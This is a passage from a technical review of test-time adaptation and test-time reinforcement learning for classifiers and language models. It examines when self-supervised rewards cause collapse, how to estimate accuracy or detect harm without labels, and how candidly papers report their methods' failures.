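Confidence rewards can nevertheless improve a model. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reported early gains, and RENT ended with higher accuracy than the source model in seven of Wang and colleagues' 30 combinations. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 6.1% to 16.7%, and the maths-specialised model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.2% to 60.8%. Accuracy can still decline after such gains, so a result from a model's best checkpoint is weak evidence of what would happen if training continued.

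### Why small sets of questions can be safer

The decline in He and colleagues' experiments depended strongly on the amount of data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps on each random subset of questions, using majority votes as labels. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions, but with 512 or more, agreement rose while accuracy fell. In three repetitions with different random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 questions and always collapsed on 512.

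A small training set may mainly teach the model particular answers, without changing how it responds to other questions. After 600 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source model was about twice as large for the model trained on 512 questions as for the one trained on 32. Training and testing on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 also gave a stable improvement. He et al. conclude that test-time training is a safe use of these rewards.

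Wang and colleagues found that TTRL can collapse even on a small set of questions, as it did with two of the five models on AIME 2025, which has only 30. Both models started out less than 1% accurate, so almost every label was wrong. The largest measured loss was on MMLU-Pro, after 80 passes over 1,351 questions, which fits He and colleagues' finding that larger sets are riskier. In a continuing stream, unrelated prompts can also change a model's other behaviour and reduce its gains in reasoning.

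A model can improve even when its labels are wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 questions on which the source model's most common answer was wrong but received more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, every label was wrong, yet the model had become more accurate on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, neither of which was in its training data.

In a similar test, the researchers trained models on one question at a time, using six questions for which a wrong solution usually received the highest reward. Each model then correctly answered two other questions that it had previously got wrong. But these were the same two that the model had corrected when trained on them directly, so it probably already leaned towards the right answers.

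In both experiments, the gains were on questions outside the training set. On the training questions, the model became more confident in its wrong answers. This matters less to a developer who wants a generally better model, but someone using TTRL to answer the training questions is worse off wherever a wrong answer has replaced a right one.

The gains may also have little to do with the labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as correct ones. Training may bring out a skill the model already has, such as setting out a calculation clearly, no matter which answer it rewards.

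That would help explain why results differ so much between models. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on eight maths questions, this time with correct labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned steadily for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Models like Llama often gave the right answer after steps that didn't support it, which suggests they were memorising answers.

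How well a model's reasoning supported its answers predicted whether it would learn, but the variety of its solutions didn't. Extra training on worked reasoning let a Llama model improve even with noisy or self-generated rewards. Most of these studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, and none used a model larger than 32 billion, so they give little direct evidence about the strongest current systems.

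### Questions with several right answers

Majority voting can also do harm when every answer it rewards is correct, because the model may almost stop giving other correct answers. The question "Which integer has a square of 49?" has two right answers, 7 and −7. If a model gives 7 in 60% of its solutions and −7 in 40%, TTRL rewards only 7. The earlier calculation also applies here, so −7 falls to 8% of solutions after two full updates, while accuracy stays at 100%.

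Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *MS-TTRL* on tasks with several valid solutions, such as finding every causal structure that fits a set of observations. Their recovery rate is the average share of a question's valid solutions that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts. When reconstructing three-dimensional structures, models trained with TTRL were almost perfectly accurate in several tests but kept giving the same solution. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate was only 9.1%.

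The MS-TTRL method uses separate signals for correctness and variety. The model checks each distinct answer several times by working backwards from it to see whether it fits the conditions of the question. Answers that usually pass receive a reward, which is larger for rarer answers. On the same task, the method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate to 57.1%.

The results were less favourable on MACE-Math, a set of maths questions that each have several solutions. MS-TTRL recovered 44.3% of the solutions and TTRL 34.4%, but the model had recovered more before adaptation. MS-TTRL's reward for variety did not prevent this loss.

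### Checking answers with tools

A vote uses only the model's own answers, but a calculation can sometimes supply independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, T³RL, that uses a second language model to turn each solution into a short Python program. T³RL runs the program and checks whether the output matches the solution's answer. Solutions that pass get extra weight in the vote, typically five votes instead of one. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

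For example, suppose six of ten solutions give a wrong answer and four give the right one, and each solution that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If two of the right solutions pass and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 12 votes to six. If two wrong solutions also pass, the wrong answer wins by 14 to 12. The method therefore depends on how reliable the checks are.

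T³RL was more accurate than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and maths test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after TTRL and 20.8% after T³RL. On MATH-500, where the model's votes were already more reliable, T³RL's advantage over TTRL was only 1.6 points. T³RL with 16 samples per question was more accurate on AIME than TTRL with 64, and its training used about 60% fewer tokens, even counting the tokens used for checks.

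The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The source model solved 52.1% of them. TTRL lowered this to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%. For these puzzles, the second model translated the statements into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 checked whether they could all be true at once.

Running a program adds information that the vote lacks but can't guarantee a correct label. If a solution misreads the question, its program may repeat the mistake and confirm the wrong answer. The second model also makes errors when translating solutions into programs. In one test, its verdicts were right 73.2% of the time. For this reason, T³RL gives extra votes to the solutions that pass instead of discarding the rest. Discarding them gave less reliable results, and with a very weak second model the labels became less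 stable than under an ordinary majority vote.

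## Detecting harm and choosing settings without labels

Anyone who runs an adaptation method has to choose a learning rate, the number of gradient steps per batch and when to stop. People usually try several values and keep the most accurate, but measuring accuracy requires labels. Without them, the operator of the roadside camera has to fix the settings in advance or find a substitute for accuracy.

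To measure how much these settings matter, Zhao and colleagues ran Tent and SHOT on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using many combinations of learning rate and number of steps. Poor combinations reduced accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT. Even at a fairly low learning rate, SHOT's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.9% with more steps per batch, then fell to 68.4% with still more.

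### Why the best model for one batch can hurt the next

Zhao and colleagues then tested their benchmark's oracle, which uses the true labels, on online adaptation. For each batch, they took up to 50 steps, kept the version of the model that was most accurate on that batch, and started the next batch from it. Accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. This happened at every learning rate they tried, and Tent and NOTE had the same problem.

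The selection rule scores a model only on the current batch, but the changes it keeps carry over to later batches. Suppose 40 of the 64 pictures in a batch show lorries. A version that has drifted towards "lorry" may get one more picture right than a balanced version, so the rule keeps it, and it then does worse on the cars in the next batch. Each selection can specialise the model a little more. Penalising movement away from the source parameters reduced the problem somewhat, but the effect varied greatly with the learning rate and number of steps, so the penalties added more settings to choose.

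### Agreement between models

One way to choose settings without labels from the new data is to compare several models with one another. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, used a pattern that earlier work had found across many networks. If one plots each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The method works as follows:

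1. Take a set of models, such as one network adapted with many different settings.
2. On labelled data like the training data, measure each model's accuracy and how often each pair agrees.
3. On the new, unlabelled data, measure how often each pair agrees.
4. Convert all these rates with the probit function, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve, and fit a line from the old agreement rates to the new ones.
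5. Apply that line to each model's accuracy on the old data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary data has a probit value of 1.64. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.75, it maps this value to 0.75 × 1.64 = 1.23, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%.

The pattern does not always hold for unadapted models. On some shifts, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, models with 92% to 95% accuracy on ordinary data ranged from 10% to 50% on the shifted data. Adaptation restored the linear pattern, and under Gaussian noise the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 12.0 points for unadapted models to 2.3 after Tent.

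Theory suggests why. For two bell-shaped classes and a linear classifier, accuracies lie exactly on a line if the shift only rescales the class averages and their spread, without changing their directions. Kim and colleagues compared the average features of each class on clean and noisy pictures. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, was 0.69 without adaptation and 0.99 with Tent.

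Models that used the same method with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps also fell on one line. On CIFAR-10-C, this let Kim and colleagues select models within 1% of the best available accuracy. Because the line slopes upwards, one can choose a method's settings by picking those that give the highest accuracy when the model adapts to labelled data of the original kind.

The estimates are less useful for deciding whether to adapt. Detecting harm means comparing the adapted model's accuracy with the source model's, and the estimate for the source model is unreliable on the very shifts where adaptation restores the linear trend the estimates rely on. On vision transformers, Kim and colleagues tested only SAR, because other methods can collapse there, so their results leave out some of the worst failures.

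### Copies of one model

A single model can also supply its own comparison. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, made ten altered copies of an adapted model with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network's intermediate features. AETTA estimates the error from how often the copies disagree with the model:

estimated error = b × share of the copies' predictions that differ from the model's

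b = (entropy of the average prediction / log K)⁻³

The estimate assumes that if 70% of copies would choose a class, that class is right 70% of the time. A failing model breaks this assumption by becoming overconfident, so the estimate is multiplied by a factor b, which grows when predictions concentrate on a few classes. Suppose the copies disagree with 5% of the roadside classifier's predictions. If its average prediction is even across the three classes, b is 1 and the estimated error is 5%. If the average is 80% bus, 10% lorry and 10% car, b is 5.1 and the estimated error is 25%. This increase is sensible if the model is collapsing, but a real convoy of buses would have the same effect.

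On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5 to 10 points. When Tent failed on a long CIFAR-100-C stream, AETTA's estimate was off by 5.9 points, while average confidence was off by 58.3. Accuracy on labelled clean images was also an unreliable estimate. On the same stream, it was off by only 1.7 points for EATA, which had failed, but by 46.1 for CoTTA. AETTA also made large errors with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where it was off by 28.3 points for RoTTA and 36.9 for SoTTA, a method designed for noisy streams.

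Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to trigger resets, either when the last five were lower than the five before or when one fell below a fixed threshold. The resets rescued two failing methods, raising Tent's accuracy by 36.8 points and EATA's by 48.6. But they also interrupted adaptation that was working, lowering accuracy by 5.7 points for SAR, 6.0 for RoTTA and 5.0 for SoTTA.

### Predictions that change during adaptation

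*The Entropy Enigma* contains an estimator called Weighted Flips, which Press and colleagues based on their finding that entropy minimisation tightens clusters of features. If a model is already accurate on a dataset, its features should already form good clusters, so adaptation should change few predictions. The method classifies 1,000 images, adapts the model for 1,000 steps with RDumb, and classifies the same images again. For every image whose prediction has changed, it adds the percentile of the source model's original confidence, written as a fraction. A formula then converts the total x into an accuracy:

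estimated accuracy (%) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

If 100 predictions change and each started at the 50th percentile of confidence, x is 50 and the estimate is 60.6%. If they started at the 90th percentile, x is 90 and the estimate is 49.8%.

Across 23 groups of datasets, the estimates for a ResNet-50 were off by an average of 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. The largest error was 21.6 points, on ImageNet-A. The formula comes from labelled data, but it also worked on other networks without refitting.

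Weighted Flips estimates the source model's accuracy, so it can't show by itself whether adaptation did harm. An operator could compare its estimate with AETTA's estimate for the adapted model, but each estimate is typically off by five points or more. The comparison might reveal a collapse, but it would miss moderate losses and the one-point losses that Tent caused on slightly brightened pictures.

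### Tests that run along the stream

Someone who watches a stream needs a test that still works when repeated after every batch. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, get round this by betting on entropy:

1. Run the source model on held-out data like its training data and record the entropy of each prediction.
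2. For each new input, find u, the share of recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has shifted, u averages 0.5.
3. Multiply an imaginary stake by 1 + ε(u − 0.5), where ε sets the size and direction of the bet and depends on earlier inputs.
4. Use the bet to set a target entropy for the input, and update the normalisation layers to move the prediction's entropy towards it.

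With ε = 1 and u = 0.8, the stake grows by 30%, and 12 such inputs in a row multiply it by 23. Without a shift, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 23 times its starting value is at most one in 23. With no shift, ε should also stay near zero, so the target almost equals the current entropy and the model barely changes. Tent, by contrast, keeps lowering entropy whether or not the data have shifted.

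But a change in entropy may or may not reduce accuracy, as Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). Their own monitor tests for a rise in the error rate. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error so far exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error on its original kind of data, plus a tolerance. To calculate the lower bound without new labels, the monitor divides predictions into uncertain and confident ones. As shares of all predictions:

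error = uncertain − uncertain but right + confident but wrong

The monitor estimates a minimum error rate by taking the share of predictions that are uncertain and subtracting the share that were uncertain but right on labelled source data. It leaves out confident errors. For example, if 45% of predictions in fog are uncertain, and 12% of predictions on the source data were uncertain but right, the error rate in fog is at least 33%, before allowing for chance. This holds as long as the "uncertain but right" share hasn't risen by more than the share of confident errors in fog.

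Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled source images, a tolerance of five points and a false-alarm probability of at most 20%. Because Tent makes all predictions more confident, they used the labelled images to reset the threshold between "uncertain" and "confident" after each update. Under severe Gaussian noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method in the main test, and it raised none on clean ImageNet images. It also detected a collapse that they caused with a very high learning rate. When the noise increased gradually, the alarm came only slightly later than one based on true labels. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the monitor failed under severe shift until the researchers replaced confidence with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

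The monitor compares the adapted model in fog with the source model on clear pictures, so it can raise an alarm even when Tent has made the model far more accurate in fog. Switching adaptation off would then reduce accuracy. Running the monitor on both models wouldn't solve this, because the monitor's assumption failed throughout for the unadapted model under severe noise on ImageNet.

The monitor can also be slow to react to a late drop in accuracy, because it tracks the average error since the start. If the error is 10% for 10,000 pictures and then jumps to 50%, the average takes more than 1,400 further pictures to pass 15%, even if every label is known.

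### Deciding case by case

The methods so far judge a model over a batch or a stream. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) instead asked whether to keep the adapted prediction for each image or scan. They studied episodic adaptation for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. On heart scans from an unfamiliar make of scanner, adaptation changed the average overlap with the correct outline by less than 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it made the segmentation worse for 58.7% of the scans.

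Their router takes one adaptation step and compares the new prediction with the source model's. It scores each case by either the share of pixels whose prediction changed or the number of separate regions in which predictions changed. Thresholds from a calibration set divide the cases into three groups by score. The router keeps the source prediction for the highest-scoring group and allows different amounts of adaptation for the other two.

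The table shows results on driving scenes in bad conditions. Fixed Tent took eight steps on every image. The change is in mean intersection over union, a measure of overlap that also runs from 0 to 1.

| | Worse with Tent | Worse with router | Source prediction kept | Average change, Tent | Average change, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 48.0% | 38.0% | 18.0% | +0.012 | +0.007 |
| Rain | 31.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% | +0.023 | +0.010 |
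| Snow | 39.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Night | 57.5% | 25.5% | 40.6% | −0.012 | −0.002 |

In fog, the share of images that improved also fell, from 52% to 44%. Keeping the source prediction for a random 18% of images would have left about 39% worse and 43% better, so the router's choice of images made little difference to these shares. Its shorter adaptation reduced the average loss on harmed images from 0.034 to 0.009, but also reduced the average gain on improved images from 0.054 to 0.023.

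The router's scores correlate with one kind of harm, the share of the changed area that became less accurate. On the heart scans, the number of changed regions had a correlation of 0.60 with this share, while entropy's correlation was only 0.03. But none of the signals Wang and colleagues tested reliably predicted which medical scans would lose overall accuracy. Except in fog, the router reduced the harmful area in the driving scenes no more than choosing the same number of images at random would have.

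On prostate scans, using the router to choose which scans to adapt was less accurate than adapting all of them. The router scored 0.739, about the same as the source model's 0.738, while a single adaptation step on every scan reached 0.752. Labelled calibration cases can show in advance whether adapting the cases a router selects would raise accuracy more than it lowers it. Cut-points also need to be reset for each kind of image. When Wang and colleagues applied a cut-point from their other medical data to photographs of the eye, it ruled out adaptation in 97.8% of cases.

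### Confident, stable errors

A hard test for all these methods is a model that is wrong but looks healthy. Suppose the roadside classifier labels every foggy lorry "bus" and every foggy bus "lorry", as confidently as it classifies clear pictures. If the three classes are equally common, its accuracy is 33%, but each class still receives a third of the predictions. Working through each method gives these results:

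| Method | Result on the swapped classes |
|---|---|
| Agreement-on-the-line | High estimated accuracy if the other models make the same swap |
| AETTA | Almost no estimated error if the altered copies repeat the swap |
| Weighted Flips | An estimate of 75.7% if the source model made the same swap and no predictions change |
| Betting on entropy | No evidence of a shift, because the entropies look normal |
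| Risk monitor | No alarm, because few predictions are uncertain |
| Router | No reason to intervene if the source model made the same swap |

If adaptation introduced the swap, the router would detect a large difference between the source and adapted predictions. A version that measures changed area might then restore the source prediction, but it would also reject an equally large correction. Weighted Flips would do worse because it would count the many changed predictions as evidence that the source model had been inaccurate.

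The risk monitor's guarantee would still hold, because it limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm, not how often it misses harm. Confident errors make the monitor's assumption easier to satisfy, because they increase how many uncertain but correct predictions it allows.

An accurate model and an inaccurate one can produce the same outputs. Collapse is easier to detect than other failures because it usually skews the predictions toward a few classes. Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on corrupted images and artistic renditions, but not on data with misleading correlations, such as ColoredMNIST.

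### What a small labelled sample adds

A few hundred labelled pictures can answer the question directly. The operator runs the source model and the adapted model on the same random sample from the current stream. Let m be the share of pictures that only the source model gets right, c the share that only the adapted model gets right, and D = m − c the drop in accuracy. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the sample size is roughly:

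n = 6.2 × (m + c − D²) / D²

For a drop of five points, this gives:

| New mistakes (m) | Corrections (c) | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 170 |
| 12% | 7% | 470 |
| 20% | 15% | 860 |

Using a separate sample for each model would take about 1,200 pictures per model if their accuracies were 60% and 55%. The paired comparison also reduces labelling, because a picture on which both models give the same answer can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on a quarter of the 470 pictures, only about 120 need labels.

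Small losses remain hard to detect. If adaptation causes new mistakes on 10% of pictures and corrects mistakes on 9%, detecting the one-point drop would take nearly 12,000 pictures. The sample also has to be recent, since a comparison made in fog is weak evidence about performance in snow. An operator who repeats the test every day needs bounds designed for repeated checks, such as those in the version of risk monitoring that uses labels.

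The operator can also use labels to choose the learning rate, provided they score each setting over several consecutive batches rather than one. The best score among 20 settings tested on the same sample will be partly due to luck, so the final comparison with the source model should use different labelled images.

The operator can look for confident errors by labelling a random sample of confident predictions for each class. If all 60 predictions sampled for a class are right, the error rate among confident predictions of that class is probably below 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce a perfect sample less than one time in 20. In the example of the swapped lorries and buses, labelling a single foggy image predicted as "bus" would reveal the error, because the image would show a lorry.

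## What adaptation papers say in their limitation sections

An operator with no labelled pictures has to rely on published tests and on what researchers write about where their own methods fail. Seven papers from 2023 to 2026 contain examples of such statements. The papers were not chosen at random, so they can't show how common each kind of statement is in the field. Most deal with collapse or wrong labels, so they probably discuss failure more than a typical adaptation paper does.

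One of the seven, *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023), describes a method for adapting to a single image at a time. The paper objects that EATA's filters leave a model too little to learn from. Under severe Gaussian noise, EATA updated a ResNet-50 on only about 10,000 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. REALM keeps uncertain pictures in the updates but gives them less weight, and it learned from about twice as many pictures as EATA did.

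The table describes passages about failure from each paper. It is incomplete because some limits the researchers concede appear only among the results.

| Paper | Passage | Conditions named | Mentions accuracy below the source model's | Gives a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues (SAR) | Abstract and method | Mixed shifts, small batches and imbalanced classes for earlier methods; "a few extremely hard cases" for SAR | For earlier methods | No |
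| Seto and colleagues (REALM) | Appendix on causes of collapse | High learning rates, mixed shifts | No | No |
| Zuo and colleagues (TTRL) | Failure section and limitations section | Unsuitable settings, too little prior knowledge | No | In the failure section |
| Chen and colleagues (ZeroSiam) | Introduction and problem statement | Long or difficult streams, weak source models | Describes collapse in earlier methods | No |
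| Lin and colleagues (TTRL-Guard) | Limitations section | Very low or very high starting accuracy, settings tuned on other data | No | Best at 30–70% starting accuracy |
| *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (DSBR) | Conclusion | Imbalanced label shifts, very small batches | No | No |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha (comparison on CIFAR-10-C) | Limitations section and conclusion | One dataset, one source model, short streams | Yes | Yes |

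Only Guha Majumdar and Saha say plainly that the methods they tested can do worse than no adaptation, and count how often this happened. They were comparing other people's methods and had none of their own to defend.

The other papers use words such as "fail" and "deteriorate", which could mean several things. Zuo and colleagues write that "TTRL fails if the model's prior knowledge is insufficient", but their evidence is that the gain shrank on harder questions, not that accuracy fell. Niu and colleagues mean that the model collapses. For an operator, a method that gains little mostly wastes computing time, while a collapsed model is useless.

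Some conditions appear in the limitation sections of papers on both image classifiers and language models. Three of the papers list a weak source model, and three list unsuitable settings. None of these sections mentions misleading correlations, such as the link between bird type and background in Waterbirds.

Researchers tend to write most frankly about the weaknesses of earlier methods. Niu and colleagues wrote that adaptation may "even harm the model performance" under mixed shifts, small batches or imbalanced classes, the three problems they designed SAR to solve. Two years later, Chen and colleagues, including two of SAR's developers, wrote that methods of this kind "still risk collapse during deployment". The introduction to a competing paper is therefore a good place to look for a method's weaknesses, though its authors have a reason to stress them.

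Niu and colleagues added a reset to SAR for hard cases. It responds to very low entropy, so it can catch a collapse but not an ordinary loss of accuracy. For example, when a stream of images corrupted with snow was sorted by class, SAR's filter and sharpness-aware updates left the ResNet-50 well below its accuracy before adaptation. Snow was not an especially hard case, since the unadapted model did worse on 11 of the 15 corruptions.

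### Conditions outside a paper's scope

Seto and colleagues designed REALM to deal with noisy images. They note that high learning rates and mixed shifts may also cause collapse, but say that "these sources of collapse are outside the scope of our work." This warning is clear and useful, but the conditions they exclude are ordinary. Images from a roadside camera contain mixed shifts whenever fog and darkness alternate, and an operator without labels can't easily tell whether a learning rate is too high.

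REALM also reduced accuracy in some cases within its scope. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, it raised a group-normalised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 30.6% to 37.8%, but lowered accuracy on frost from 47.3% to 43.6% and on defocus blur from 19.8% to 18.4%. The unadapted model was more accurate on both corruptions than any of the six adaptation methods in the comparison. Seto and colleagues describe REALM's result on frost as "competitive with the top performing method", without mentioning that the top performer was the unadapted model.

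REALM also relies on a filter from EATA that screens out predictions resembling earlier ones. When Seto and colleagues removed the filter, accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 26.1% to 9.2%, about half the source model's 18.0%. They present this as evidence that the filter is important, but it also means that REALM's way of weighting uncertain pictures isn't enough on its own to prevent harm.

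### How capable the source model has to be

Lin and colleagues give the most specific condition of this kind, writing that TTRL-Guard works best when the model initially answers about 30% to 70% of questions correctly. Right answers are too rare to protect below that range, and few questions are at risk above it.

The reported accuracy figures don't clearly support the 30% to 70% range. The source model's accuracy fell within it in three of the 12 tested combinations of model and question set. TTRL-Guard beat TTRL by an average of 2.8 points in those three and by 3.6 points in the other nine. Its largest advantage, 8.5 points, came on AIME 2025 with a model that started at 6.4%. The abstract highlights this result as a 54% relative improvement. But with 30 questions and four answers to each, 8.5 points is only about ten answers, so the comparison is too noisy to establish a different range.

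According to the same section, settings chosen on one dataset may work badly on another, "necessitating dataset-specific tuning". TTRL-Guard has at least 11 settings, including thresholds, weights and the length of its history. Tuning them for accuracy on each new dataset would normally require labels, and the method's main attraction is that it works without them.

Zuo and colleagues describe failed training runs, but they do not mention the drops in accuracy in their main results in either the failure section or the limitations section. The 7B model lost a little accuracy on GPQA, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024. The Mistral-Nemo drop is weak evidence of harm, because it amounts to about four right answers out of 480. Even so, they claim in the abstract that TTRL "consistently improves performance".

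### DSBR's stated limit and its results

DSBR gives less weight to classes that the model predicts often, so it needs a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* has no limitations section, but it warns in its conclusion that this estimate "may deteriorate in a few specific cases", such as imbalanced label shifts and batches that are very small for the number of classes.

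The paper's results in the table show how much this affects average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. The setting α controls how slowly the estimate changes and defaults to 0.9.

| Network and stream | Source model | Tent | DSBR, α = 0.9 | DSBR, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, shuffled | 39.8% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Vision transformer, imbalanced label shift | 39.8% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
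| Vision transformer, one image at a time | 39.8% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-50, shuffled | 31.4% | 32.2% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, imbalanced label shift | 31.4% | 30.3% | 38.2% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-50, one image at a time | 31.4% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 41.6% |

Under the label shift, the vision transformer with the default setting was 22.2 points less accurate than on the shuffled stream. It was still 2.4 points better than the source model, so DSBR did not reduce accuracy on average. But plain Tent, which DSBR is meant to improve on, did 10.8 points better. The paper reports only the average for this test, and a gain as small as 2.4 points could hide losses on some corruption types.

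A calculation suggests why the default does badly when images arrive class by class. Suppose each of 1,000 classes has an estimated share of 0.1%. In a batch of 64, the model correctly assigns 50 images to one class and assigns one image, probably by mistake, to another.

| | Estimated share of the common class | Estimated share of the stray image's class | Weight of the stray image relative to a correct one |
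|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 7.9% | 0.25% | 32 times |
| α = 0.99 | 0.88% | 0.11% | 8 times |

With the default, the estimate reacts so strongly to one batch that a probable mistake has far more influence than a correct prediction. A slower estimate reduces this effect. On the vision transformer, α = 0.99 recovered 14 of the 22.2 points and was better than the default in every row of the accuracy table. The paper reports this setting only for ImageNet-C, so it is unclear whether it would suit medical data with two or three classes.

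The conclusion identifies the right condition but omits the size of the drop and the fact that changing one setting greatly reduces it. Another limit appears only in an appendix. On the medical datasets, DSBR raised the vision transformers' balanced accuracy by an average of 2.6 points but also raised their expected calibration error by 1.2 points.

### Why limitation sections are often short

Authors have fair reasons to keep limitation sections short. Papers have page limits, and Niu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both moved even their detailed discussion of related work to an appendix to save space. Authors may also worry that reviewers will hold an admitted loss of accuracy against the paper.

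To save computing time, Guha Majumdar and Saha ran their batch-size and long-stream tests on six of the 15 corruptions. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, each of the 34 source models for the medical datasets took about ten hours to train, or about 340 hours in total. Running DSBR with a ResNet on all 20 pairs of hospitals, five times each, took about four hours. Repeating an adaptation test therefore takes much less computing time than training more source models to try it on.

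The first paper on a method can't describe weaknesses nobody has found yet. Zuo and colleagues call TTRL "an initial exploration" and promise more analysis of settings and prior knowledge in later revisions. About a year later, Lin and colleagues published their count of the questions that models answer worse after TTRL.

Researchers can also overlook a problem in their own tests. Guha Majumdar and Saha wrote the most thorough limitations section of the seven. They note that all their results come from one dataset and one source model, and that they didn't record confidence for individual images, which limits what they can conclude about why predictions changed. But they don't mention their filter threshold of 0.05, which probably left their version of EATA almost inactive. Seto and colleagues used that value for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 0.4 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

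None of these reasons explains why so few of the passages contain figures. If a paper already has a table of results for each corruption, counting the corruptions on which the method lowered accuracy takes a minute and no computing time.

### What an informative section would report

Four items would answer many of an operator's questions. The table fills them in for REALM, using information that is already in the paper.

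| Item | REALM |
|---|---|
| Share of conditions harmed | Two of 15 corruption types on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, none of 15 on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-26, all at the highest severity |
| Worst case | A loss of 3.7 points, on frost |
| Stream length | 50,000 images per corruption on ImageNet-C, 10,000 on CIFAR-10-C |
| How the researchers chose the settings | Mostly copied from SAR; they did not tune the learning rate for the two new loss parameters |

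A paper that reports the share of conditions harmed also needs to describe those conditions. REALM's figures don't cover mild corruptions, which caused all of Tent's losses in the CIFAR-10-C comparison.

The worst case should cover individual runs as well as conditions, because a method can work in most runs and collapse in a few. Seto and colleagues averaged REALM's results over three runs. If a method collapses in 10% of runs, three runs will include no collapse 73% of the time. A paper should also state how many runs failed and how it handled their results. Seto and colleagues had a few runs of a rival method, surgical fine-tuning, end with the same prediction for every image, so they used published figures for two noise corruptions instead. They disclose the substitution but not the exact number of failed runs.

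To interpret stream length, a reader needs to know how many images the stream contained, how many updates the model made, whether it was ever reset, and how accurate it was at the end. For TTRL, the equivalent of stream length is the number of passes through the questions. Zuo and colleagues used 10 for MATH-500, 30 for AMC and 80 for AIME 2024, and explain that smaller and harder sets need more. Users can take some guidance from this for a new set of questions, but they still can't tell when to stop.

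A paper should report how many values of each setting the researchers tried and whether they used test labels to choose among them. Seto and colleagues tried three learning rates for REALM's loss parameters, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged only from 37.2% to 38.5%. They did not adopt the best value for their main results because they had no proper validation set. The choice therefore matters little on this benchmark, and the main result doesn't depend on selecting the best value after seeing the test results.

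Differences in software setup may also change how much a method appears to reduce accuracy. With one image at a time on ImageNet-C, Tent lowered the group-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.1 points in tests by Niu and colleagues, but by only 0.6 points in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. The later paper attributes its generally higher results for existing methods to installing the software with the package manager pip instead of conda.
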